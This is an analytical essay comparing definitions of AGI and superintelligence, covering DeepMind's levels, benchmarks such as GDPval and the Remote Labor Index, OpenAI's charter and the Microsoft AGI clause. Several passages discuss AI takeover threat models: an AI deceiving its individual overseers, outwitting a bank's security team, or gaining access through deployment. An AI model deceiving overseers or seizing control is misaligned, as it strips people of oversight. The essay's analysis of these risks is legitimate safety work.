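In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out how DeepMind intends to prevent its systems from causing severe harm. They plan for Level 4 systems, which perform at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They named this level "Exceptional", and Morris and colleagues adopted the name in place of "Virtuoso".

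Shah and colleagues chose Level 4 as a compromise. They prepare for systems that don't exist yet, because waiting for clear evidence of severe harm would mean waiting too long, but they consider only dangers they can foresee from current methods. Level 4 covers AI agents, new concepts that a system learns for itself, and some forms of self-improvement. They leave the new risks of superintelligence for later work. They see no fundamental barrier that would stop AI at human level, but they expect its abilities to grow without large sudden jumps as developers add computing power and research effort. If so, work on Level 4 should leave time to prepare for more capable systems.

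The 99th percentile also matters for safety. Shah and colleagues say that supervising a system becomes harder as its lead over the overseer grows, so their plan uses AI to help with oversight. Individuals or small teams check an AI's work, and a Level 4 AI would be better than nearly all of them at most of what they check. Morris and colleagues similarly worried that an AI able to outperform its operators on many tasks might deceive them, and they expected many extreme risks to appear at Levels 4 and 5.

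Individuals are the right comparison for this danger, because the AI must deceive an individual operator. That comparison is less useful for judging whether the AI could hold out against a government that had noticed the deception. Shah and colleagues mention in a footnote that merely automating existing human abilities and running them at much larger scale and speed could produce results beyond anything people accomplish. A large number of Level 4 systems might therefore outperform large groups of experts, as DeepMind's 2026 definition of superintelligence requires, while each system remained at Level 4.

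### The well-educated adult

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues use a less demanding comparison. *A Definition of AGI* requires an AI to match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They say explicitly that they don't mean a superhuman composite of everything that well-educated adults know and can do.

Hendrycks and colleagues base their tests on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological theory that divides human thinking into broad abilities and on which most modern intelligence tests draw. They adapt ten of these abilities for machines and make each worth 10 points out of 100. They then split each ability into narrower ones with their own points. Within auditory processing, for instance, recognising speech earns up to 4 points and keeping a musical beat earns 1. A system's score is the sum of its points, and a score of 100% counts as AGI.

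| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

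In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only these two models, although better ones had been released. The paper counts the abstract puzzles of the ARC-AGI tests as on-the-spot reasoning, a category in which GPT-5 lost three points. The newest of these tests, ARC-AGI-3, puts the player in a game-like environment with unexplained rules and counts the moves the player needs to solve it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, once leading models understand how an environment works, they generally need about as many moves as people do.

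*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades competing definitions of AGI, gives Hendrycks and colleagues' definition high marks for specifying exactly which people it uses. That seems generous. The definition's standard is a "well-educated adult", but Hendrycks and colleagues explain in their limitations that 100% stands for a "highly proficient" individual who has mastered everything they test, and that a college degree isn't enough. Their tests range from calculus and microeconomics to ancient sculpture and musical rhythm. If an ordinary graduate had an 80% chance of mastering each of the ten areas, and the areas were independent, only about 11% of graduates would master all ten. Correlation between the areas would raise that figure, but many well-educated adults would still score below 100%.

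Adding up the points can also hide a serious weakness. The authors admit that an AI could score 90% while storing no long-term memories, like a person with amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten results. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* replaces the simple average with a family of averages, some of which are much lower when the results are uneven. The family includes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten results. GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because one of its results is zero.

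An AI could pass this test and fail DeepMind's, or the reverse. A well-educated adult knows some chemistry and some law, but much less than a median chemist or a median lawyer, so a machine that scored 100% might fall below Competent at most professional tasks. Conversely, a machine that can't form lasting memories may still do a lawyer's work if its developers let it reread the whole case file every time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and give no credit for them. Morris and colleagues would count the work, because they judge systems by what they accomplish, whatever the method.

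### Building a human baseline

All these standards require somebody to test people as well as machines. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, did this for the skill of designing AI research experiments and drawing the right conclusions from the results. They wrote eight research tasks on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each expert had research experience in the subject of their task and was paid for 4 to 16 hours of background reading. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

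The experts and the models could describe experiments but not run them, and the same AI coding agent ran them for everyone. Each had up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip and 120 hours of elapsed time. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing each side needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the model's "compute multiplier" was 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first among the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

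On DeepMind's scale, this baseline would fall between Competent and Expert, at about the 75th percentile of experts of this kind. The best of n people drawn at random from a group is, on average, at the n ÷ (n + 1) point of that group, and twenty-four experts for eight tasks makes three per task. Jaffe and Sherburn would have needed nine experts per task to reach the 90th percentile on average, and 99 per task to reach the 99th. The average human attempt cost $9,123, including wages and computing. At that price, a baseline for eight tasks in one field would cost about $660,000 at the 90th percentile and about $7.2 million at the 99th.

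People with recent experience at leading laboratories are not a random sample of AI researchers, so the baseline's percentile among all AI researchers is probably higher. A different person could win each task, so Opus 5.5 was competing with the combined best results of up to eight people. An expert who was the best at one task might have done badly on the other seven.

Jaffe and Sherburn stress that the multiplier depends on the skill of the experts they found. If stronger experts had reached the same scores in half the time, the multiplier would have been about 1.15. Other conditions favoured the humans. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, so a laboratory could have paid for 32 of the model's attempts for the price of one expert's.

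The tasks came with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the model, because the experts who set the baseline had been able to see their scores. The test also doesn't cover choosing which problems to work on.

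Still, this is evidence about the ability to design better machines, which Good's argument depends on. An AI now does one important part of that work more efficiently than the best of three specialists, at least on tasks with a clear score.

When the baseline is made of expert opinions, a test can show that a machine has caught up with people but is much less able to show that it has passed them. Anthropic, for example, built a test of 92 pairs of research proposals. AI safety researchers had judged one proposal in each pair to be better, and Anthropic estimated that other researchers agree with these judgements about 77% of the time. A model that matched the researchers would also score about 77%, and one with better judgement might score lower because it would disagree with them more often.

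### Objections to any human standard

*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) describes an imaginary technology company that invites you to try its new human-level AI. You give it two tasks, and it fails both. The company replies that most people can't do them either, so the machine is working as advertised.

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) makes a formal argument against the kind of vague standard mocked in the story. People differ in talent, culture, education and the tools they use, and nobody has fixed a standard set of tasks or a way to combine the results, so "human-level" has no definite reference. Majumdar thinks a claim about general ability has meaning only if it specifies a family of tasks, how often each kind comes up, how to score them, and limits on time, computing and other resources.

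The mix of tasks alone can determine whether a person or a machine has the higher average score. Suppose a person scores 0.9 at conversation and 0.1 at long arithmetic, while a machine scores 0.5 and 1.0. If the two kinds of task are equally common, the machine averages 0.75 and the person 0.5. If nine tasks in ten are conversation, the person averages 0.82 and the machine 0.55.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object that human intelligence isn't general. They argue that evolution prepared us for a limited range of tasks, and that we don't notice how limited it is. For example, an ordinary computer program now easily beats Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. They argue that Carlsen is good only compared with other humans, who are bad at chess. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind,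 and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, so the ability is theoretical.

Their own proposal still compares AI with humans, though they may well be right that "general" is the wrong word for people. They propose an AI that can learn to "exceed humans at anything important that we can do" and fill in gaps where people have no ability, but they don't specify which humans it must exceed.

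Legg and Hutter's universal score really does leave people out. For an agent π, it is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ, which are roughly all the tasks a computer could set. V is how well the agent is expected to do in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 30 bits, about one in a billion.

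Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. As Goldfeder and colleagues note, Legg and Hutter accepted that there were practical problems with turning their measure into a usable test. The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe the environments.

For anyone worried about takeover, the weights are a bigger problem than the arithmetic. The tasks that matter for gaining power, such as persuading a minister or breaking into a bank, take place in environments that need very long descriptions. An environment whose description is only 1,000 bits long, shorter than this paragraph, has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹. An agent could fail every such task and lose almost nothing from its score, and a tiny improvement at simple games would more than make up for the loss, so even a very high score wouldn't show that the agent could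 outwit anybody.

Whether an AI could take control depends partly on the people who would resist it, so a claim about takeover has to compare the AI with those people. If chess decided who ran the world, a computer could take over by beating Carlsen, even though it plays imperfectly. Majumdar's demands can be met here, because the purpose of the comparison determines which tasks and people to compare. To judge whether an AI could hack into a bank, testers should compare its hacking skill with that of the bank's security team, using the tools and time that each would have. The 99th percentile of skilled adults is useful for this only if it approximates the people guarding the bank, who work as a team rather than individually.

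## Economically valuable work: OpenAI's definition

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition selects tasks by their economic value, whereas Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks that a general system has to do.

OpenAI also promised that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, so OpenAI would need its definition of AGI to judge whether the promise applied.

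### Taking the charter's wording apart

OpenAI didn't specify which humans it meant. The natural reading is the people who now do the work, so an AI dentist would be compared with working dentists. This comparison class resembles DeepMind's skilled adults, but employers and customers determine who belongs to it, so it includes a bad plumber who still finds customers and leaves out an excellent one who has retired. OpenAI also didn't specify the standard, so the AI might have to beat the typical plumber or the best one. The AI must exceed that standard, but any margin is enough.

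The words "highly autonomous" restrict which AI systems count. Software that lets one accountant do the work of ten may be very valuable, but it doesn't qualify if the accountant still has to run it. OpenAI didn't specify how long a system must work without help. The definition also uses the plural "systems", so a thousand separate programs, each better than people at one occupation, could together count as artificial general intelligence even if none of them could do a second job.

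"Most" is the hardest word to interpret, because it could refer to a share of tasks, hours or money. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), about 80% of American job tasks, weighted by working time, are exposed to either robots or language models. Exposure is a much weaker standard than being outperformed, since robots can do most of the tasks exposed to them only in limited settings. Robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks, which make up 34% of working hours, but they are cheap enough to compete with people for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. The charter's definition doesn't mention price, so it is unclear whether a robot that does a job well, but at ten times the cost of a human worker, has outperformed that worker.

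Anthropic's figures imply that physical tasks take up about 45% of working hours. If work is measured by hours, a computer program with no robot body could therefore meet OpenAI's definition only if it outperformed people at roughly nine-tenths of the remaining work. Measuring work by pay would make the definition somewhat easier to meet, because the workers most exposed to robots tend to earn less.

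### Other wordings

OpenAI's leaders and the press have changed the definition when restating it. In 2019, *The OpenAI Mission*, by company founders Brockman and Sutskever, replaced "highly autonomous" with "automated", which is a lower bar, since even simple machines such as car washes are automated. It also likened AGI to a "hyper-effective company", although the charter doesn't compare AGI with groups. Fortune (2025) limited the definition to cognitive tasks, and Fortune (2026) changed "most" economically valuable work to "all".

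| Wording | Range of tasks | Margin | AI side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, 2018 | Most economically valuable work | Outperforms | Highly autonomous systems |
| Brockman and Sutskever, 2019 | Most economically valuable work | Outperforms | Automated systems |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Blank ("generally") | Smarter | AI systems |
| Fortune's paraphrase, 2025 | Most economically valuable cognitive tasks | As good or better | An AI system |
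| Fortune's paraphrase, 2026 | All economically valuable work | As good or better | An automated system |

The changes in wording can affect which systems count as AGI. An AI that outperformed people at every desk job but couldn't lay bricks might easily meet the 2025 paraphrase, narrowly meet the charter's definition and fail to meet the 2026 paraphrase.

OpenAI itself made the largest change in 2023, when it described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", dropping work, pay and autonomy from the definition. A system that only answered questions, and left people to act on the answers, could be generally smarter than humans without being highly autonomous. The thousand single-job programs could pass the charter's test even though none of them was generally smarter than any human.

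News coverage used both wordings when OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026. Greg Brockman, now the company's president, told reporters "I think we're there", but left readers to decide. The Next Web (2026) reported his remark alongside the "generally smarter" wording, while Information Age used the charter's. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He doubted that Astra had matched "all human cognitive capabilities", and he may well be right, but a system could fail at many trivial tasks and still outperform people at most paid work.

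By then OpenAI had largely stopped relying on the term. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), used "AGI" twice without defining it, while the charter uses it twelve times. The new principles are about spreading power and prosperity widely. They contain no promise to stop competing, only an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on safety before going further. Heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a shift in focus from the risks of a future AGI to AI as a tool that is already changing society.

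### Why the economy needs a date

Suppose people in an economy spend 60% of their money on paperwork, 30% on nursing and 10% on roofing. An AI that outperforms humans only at paperwork would outperform them at 60% of the work by value, so it would count as AGI under OpenAI's definition.

Several companies then start selling similar AIs, and competition cuts the price of paperwork by 90%. The same paperwork now costs 6 and the whole economy is worth 46, so the AI does 6 ÷ 46, or 13%, of the work by value. The AI is as capable as before, but it no longer meets the definition because the price of its work fell.

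Lower prices usually lead people to buy more, but in this example they would have to buy almost seven times as much paperwork to bring its value back to 40, half of the total. Counting human working hours instead of money makes the problem worse, because once the AI does all the paperwork, people work only in nursing and roofing, which the AI doesn't do.

The solution is to fix the date of the economy. Measured at the prices people paid before the AI arrived, its share stays at 60% however cheap it becomes. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, used a fixed bundle of work in this way to measure what they call "autoflation", the fall in the cost of getting the whole bundle done:

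autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest acceptable cost of each job ÷ sum of what people charged for each job)

In the three-job economy, the bundle used to cost 100 and now costs 46, so autoflation is 54%. Autoflation rises as the AI gets cheaper, while the AI's share at current prices falls.

The choice of date matters. Most people in 1800 worked on farms, and modern machinery far outperforms them, so a date that early makes the test too easy. A date after AI has pushed prices down brings back the original problem. The year before AI began to affect prices would be a sensible choice, but the charter's definition doesn't specify a date.

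A fixed date also leaves out jobs that don't exist yet. Mazeika and colleagues note that the electronic calculator replaced people who did arithmetic for a living but couldn't do the jobs they took next. They think an AI that could automate all of today's remote work would probably have enough general skill to learn new jobs as they appeared. If so, an AI that passed a test based on the jobs of 2025 would soon pass one based on the jobs of 2035. That seems plausible for a single system, but much less plausible for a thousand programs that each do one job.

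### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, it picked the occupations with the highest total wages that are mainly digital, meaning that at least 60% of their tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, can be done on a computer. The resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year, which is well under half of all American wages, so even a perfect score would not show that an AI outperforms people at "most" work by value.

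Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a finished product made by an expert, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Each task takes an expert seven hours on average. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the expert's product with the AI's without being told which was which, and chose the better one or declared a tie. Each comparison took over an hour. The graders agreed with one another 71% of the time.

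The best of the seven models that Patwardhan and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. That figure looks closer to equality than it was. If two workers are equally good and graders declare a tie in a share t of cases, each worker wins half of the rest, so

score of an equal worker = (1 − t) ÷ 2 + t = (1 + t) ÷ 2

Because ties count toward the score, a worker equal to the experts would score 57%, not 50%, if 14% of comparisons were ties. The difference between wins and ties also matters for the charter's definition, which requires the AI to outperform people. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 71%, but it outperformed the experts in only 50% of comparisons and tied with them in 21%.

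Scores have since risen too high for ties to leave the result in doubt. In April 2026 OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI did not publish a GDPval score when it released GPT-6 Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* called this an odd omission, since GDPval was built to measure the kind of work described in the charter's definition.

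The experts were probably better than the typical worker in their occupations, so GDPval is stricter than the charter requires in this respect. It is easier in other respects. Patwardhan and colleagues gave the models all the relevant information at the start, and found that the models did worse with less of it. GDPval also leaves out physical work, tasks that depend on unwritten know-how, and communication between people, although its occupations include concierges and social workers, who presumably earn much of their pay by talking to people.

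### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tested AI systems on whole freelance projects instead. Most of the 240 projects were past work bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork. One project is to make a 3D model of some earbuds and five animations of their features, and another is to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for a particular set of instruments. On average, the projects took people 29 hours and cost $633, although half cost $200 or less.

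The AI receives the client's brief and files and produces the finished work alone, which is closer to "highly autonomous" work than most tests require. Three people compare the result with the freelancer's version and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The share of projects that pass is the "automation rate".

Manus, the best of the six agents that Mazeika and colleagues first tested, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. Those projects were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the $143,991 total. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 each completed 2.1% of the projects, but Sonnet's were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858. So even within one test, an AI's share of the work depends on whether "most" refers to the number of projects or their dollar value.

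The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate had risen to 15.8% by July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had that rate, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since then.

Each AI had up to 24 hours per project. The spending limit per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the others, because Fable 5 cost more to run. Half the freelancers charged $200 or less, so on some small projects an AI could match the freelancer's work but cost more than the freelancer. Such projects count toward the automation rate but would not count toward autoflation.

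### How one model can score 85% and 6%

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of comparisons on one test and 6.3% of projects on the other.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, written by experts for the test | 240, mostly past freelance jobs |
| Typical product | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, design, audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
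| Judges decide | Which product is better, or a tie | Whether a client would accept the AI's version as at least equally good |
| Best score in 2025 paper | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

Brand and Burnham attributed the gap partly to the length of the projects and partly to AI's general weakness with images, sound and video. Later results from the Center for AI Safety count against the first explanation. Models did no worse on Remote Labor Index projects that took people longer, and if anything did slightly better. They could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they failed to transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

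The kind of work is probably the main reason. Models were already fairly good at writing, research and software, and Mazeika and colleagues deliberately included many other fields. The available tools made this work harder still. Brand and Burnham note that some of the test computers couldn't run Photoshop, so the models had to use less capable free programs.

Judging may also contribute. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. Anyone who looked only at the picture might have been impressed. An AI judge tested by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human judges did. GDPval's graders are human professionals, but Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about whether they judged as paying customers would or were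 swayed by appearances.

Each test's results hold for its own tasks. If digital work consisted only of jobs like those in GDPval and jobs like those in the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 would match or beat professionals at half or more of it if the GDPval kind made up at least 56% of the total. Nobody has measured the real mix, and both tests leave out much digital work, such as tutoring and managing a team.

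Brand and Burnham expect that even AI systems with very high scores would change jobs more than replace them. Workers would spend less time producing things and more time deciding what to ask for and checking the results, much as programmers already do. An AI that relies on people to do both might outperform them at most tasks without being highly autonomous.

### The clause in the Microsoft contract

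For several years, a great deal of money depended on the definition. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. The charter's definition is not exact enough for a contract like that.

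In December 2024, The Information reported how OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI. According to The Decoder's summary, *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and also be able to earn the maximum returns due to early investors, around $100 billion. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

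The profit threshold is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but it measures profit, which depends on competition as well as ability. Suppose three companies each built an AI that beat people at every job. Competition could push prices down to the cost of running the computers, as it did for paperwork in the three-job economy, and perhaps none of the companies would ever earn $100 billion. A much weaker AI with no competitors could be more profitable. The threshold makes little sense as a definition of a machine's ability, although it was a reasonable way to make sure investors got their money before Microsoft lost its rights.

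Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft worried that it would declare this too early, according to Fortune. The agreement that OpenAI (2025) then announced required a panel of independent experts to verify any such declaration. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Its share of OpenAI's revenue would last until the panel verified AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. The panel's decision could therefore have cost Microsoft a lot of money, but the companies had not published the definition of AGI that the panel would apply.

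The arrangement lasted six months. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft kept its licence until 2032 but lost its exclusivity. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, and The Decoder reported the same. So when Brockman said in September that he thought OpenAI had built AGI, his statement didn't change what either company owed the other.

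### What the market doesn't pay for

Rebecca Johnson, an AI governance researcher at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the charter's definition contains "a value judgement" about what counts as economically valuable. For example, a nanny's work counts, but the market puts no price on the same work when a parent does it unpaid.

A more important gap for judging the danger of takeover is that there is little market for seizing power. Companies do pay for some relevant work, such as advertising, lobbying and security testing, and governments pay for weapons research. But military spending is only a few percent of the world economy, and there is hardly any open market for blackmail or coups. An AI could therefore outperform people at most economically valuable work and still be very bad at strategy and coercion.

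An AI can also become dangerous without meeting OpenAI's definition of AGI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states that the model reached the company's "Critical" warning threshold for cybersecurity after it found unknown flaws in well-protected web browsers and used them to run its own code. Yet the same model scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, one of the professional-work tests in OpenAI's results.

In 2023 OpenAI said it would act as if the risks of AGI and the systems that follow it were existential, that is, threats to humanity's survival or its whole future. But it also called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". Its warning of "grievous harm to the world" was about a "superintelligent AGI" with the wrong goals, and the charter's definition of AGI doesn't require superintelligence.

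Still, passing the charter's test would matter a great deal for control, mainly because employers would then put the AI to work. The definition requires only ability, so an AI could meet it while its developer kept it in a laboratory with no access to anything. But a company that could sell most of the economy's labour would have a very strong reason to sell it. Huge numbers of copies would then be writing software, moving money and running power stations, and people might lose influence because employers no longer needed them. An AI that had taken over most paid work might already be doing the job of a bank's security team and have its passwords, while an outside AI would have to beat that team to break in.

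## Teams, companies and research fields as the standard

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index compare an AI with one professional at a time, although many large jobs need a team. In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a notation for how many people an AI is compared with and how much time they have.

A *t-AGI* is a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert has time t. A one-second AGI must recognise objects in pictures, a one-hour AGI must diagnose patients and give legal opinions, and a one-month AGI must supervise large projects and make new scientific discoveries. Ngo thought a one-year AGI would have to beat people at basically everything. Some projects take people longer than a year, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, but he argued that people can almost always split them into parts that don't require fully understanding the whole.

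A *(t, n)-AGI* beats any group of n people who work together for time t. Ngo typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which could beat all of humanity working together for a year.

| Task | Time | People |
|---|---|---|
| Saying what is in a photograph | 1 second | 1 |
| Diagnosing a patient | 1 hour | 1 |
| Reviewing a scientific paper | 1 day | 1 |
| Playing Garry Kasparov at chess by public vote | 4 months | Over 50,000 |
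| Developing a drug at the imagined drug company | Several years | 2,000 |
| A decade's work in a specialised research field | 10 years | Tens of thousands |

Setting n to 1 gives a stricter standard than the original definition. A (1 day, 1)-AGI has to beat anyone who has a day, including the best expert alive, and not just most experts, as a one-day AGI does. The notation limits only the people's time. Ngo didn't specify how many copies of the AI run or for how long, because he expected that an AI able to do a task at all would nearly always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power.

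Time and people aren't interchangeable. A group of 365 people with one day each has as many working days as one person with a year. The group could check thousands of contracts in that day, but it would struggle to write a good novel.

### DeepMind's expert collective

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al., June 2026, since revised) uses a much smaller group than humanity as its standard. It compares superintelligence with an *expert collective*, a large, well-coordinated group of human experts working on one problem.

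| Place | AGI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison class | Individual people today | Groups of tens of thousands of experts |
| Standard | The median | The best that such a group could achieve |
| Margin | Roughly equal | Reliably better, and perhaps ten times faster |
| Range of tasks | Most cognitive tasks | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity |
| AI side | "A system" | Possibly millions of instances |
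| Conditions | Blank | The experts have ten years and the technology of 2010 |

A group this large is about the size of an entire specialised research field or a big corporation. The group's best possible result may come from its best member or from a team of the ideal size. If one mathematician would do better alone than with 20,000 colleagues, the AI has to beat that mathematician, so a badly organised group can't make the test easier.

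Genewein and colleagues define AGI less carefully. They equate it with the "Competent" level in DeepMind's earlier scale, but that level compares AI with the median skilled adult, which is a much higher standard than theirs for specialist work such as reading X-rays.

The definition specifies a date for the technology because people become more capable as their tools improve. Genewein and colleagues point out that without a date, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. They consider ten years and the technology of 2010 too little to build one. The world's AI researchers and chip makers started from that technology in 2010 and had not built a superintelligence by 2020, which supports this judgment.

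However, the date makes some tasks much easier for the AI. Biologists in 2010 had no program that could reliably predict the shapes of proteins. An AI could beat 20,000 of them at this and still do no better than one student using AlphaFold today. A system could therefore meet the definition but lose to a company with modern tools. Similarly, a machine could exceed the baselines that Bostrom fixed at 2014 and be weaker than the people of its own time.

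Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, "human obsolescence", under which an AI would be superintelligent if it did virtually as well alone as with a large group of people. Suppose an AI solves 90 of 100 research problems by itself, people without AI solve 20, and the AI and the people together solve 97. The AI is far ahead of the people, but it doesn't qualify because they still add something. This bar is higher than the one in the definition they chose, and possibly much higher, because people who work with a powerful AI may become far more capable themselves. They also thought the name would mislead, because even if people could add nothing to the AI's thinking, somebody would still have to direct it towards results that people find useful.

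Nobody is likely to run the test that Genewein and colleagues chose. If 20,000 experts cost $100,000 a year each, ten years of their work on a single task would cost $20 billion. A more practical test would give the AI problems that real research fields worked on for a decade and compare the results. AI has already done better than a whole field on some of these problems. Genewein and colleagues mention the 2026 proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, a problem mathematicians had worked on for decades. One such success doesn't make a system superintelligent by their definition, which covers virtually all tasks.

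A (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI has to beat far more labour than DeepMind's experts can supply. If "tens of thousands" means 50,000, the experts do 500,000 years of work in ten years, and humanity does 16,000 times as much in Ngo's single year. But DeepMind's experts have longer to learn from their mistakes. They might solve a problem that needs ten long experiments, each depending on the result of the last, when eight billion people with one year could not. Ngo's notation relies on such problems being rare.

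### Corporations, organisations and expert ensembles

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) describes superintelligence only as future AI systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". It then uses companies as a yardstick in a forecast that, within ten years, AI systems could conceivably surpass experts in most fields and do as much work as one of the largest companies of 2023.

Unlike a comparison with experts, which is about ability, a comparison with a corporation is about quantity. If a corporation employs 500,000 people and each copy of an AI does the work of ten, 50,000 copies would match the corporation's output, even if no copy could do anything that a good employee couldn't. A system could also match the output of a giant retailer without being able to design an aircraft.

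In July 2024 OpenAI showed its employees a five-level scale of AI progress. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) lists the levels, in order, as chatbots, human-level problem solving, agents that take actions, AI that helps with invention, and AI that can do the work of an entire organisation. At Level 5, the organisation could be any size, and the AI only has to do its work, not do it better. Goldman noted that neither AGI nor superintelligence appears on the scale, so it was unclear which level OpenAI would count as either.

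In 2026, the usual comparison was again with individuals. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), a report on an OpenAI policy paper, describes superintelligence as the point at which AI can outperform the smartest humans.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* changes the comparison class between its top two levels. "Full AGI" has to equal human professionals in every family of tasks, though it must also deliver whole projects at a price that competes with expert teams. Superintelligence has to beat "expert ensembles". The scale doesn't specify how many experts belong to an ensemble, which matters because an AI might beat a team of three engineers but lose to a team of thirty.

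The scale does include a useful measure of what a group adds. Testers give one agent a task, then give the same task to several agents that share the same total budget:

gain from teamwork = (best group score − single agent's score) ÷ (1 − single agent's score)

A perfect score is 1, so if one agent scores 0.6 and the best group scores 0.8, the gain is 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or half of the possible improvement. Because the budget stays the same, the group can improve only by organising the work better. The scale also deducts points when the agents deadlock or chatter. Human teams are harder to measure this way because adding a person normally adds working hours too.

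### How members' efforts combine

The psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks by how the members' contributions combine. On an *additive* task, such as shovelling snow or screening thousands of compounds, everyone's efforts add up. On a *disjunctive* task, such as solving a riddle, the best member decides the result. On a *conjunctive* task, such as climbing a mountain on one rope, the weakest member decides the result.

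Suppose three people have abilities of 10, 6 and 2, and a machine has an ability of 11, so it beats each of them.

| Kind of task | The team's result | The machine, with 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 10 + 6 + 2 = 18 | Loses |
| Disjunctive | 10 | Wins narrowly |
| Conjunctive | 2 | Wins easily |

Real teams usually do worse than this, because members get in one another's way or make less effort when others are working too. Steiner called the difference "process loss".

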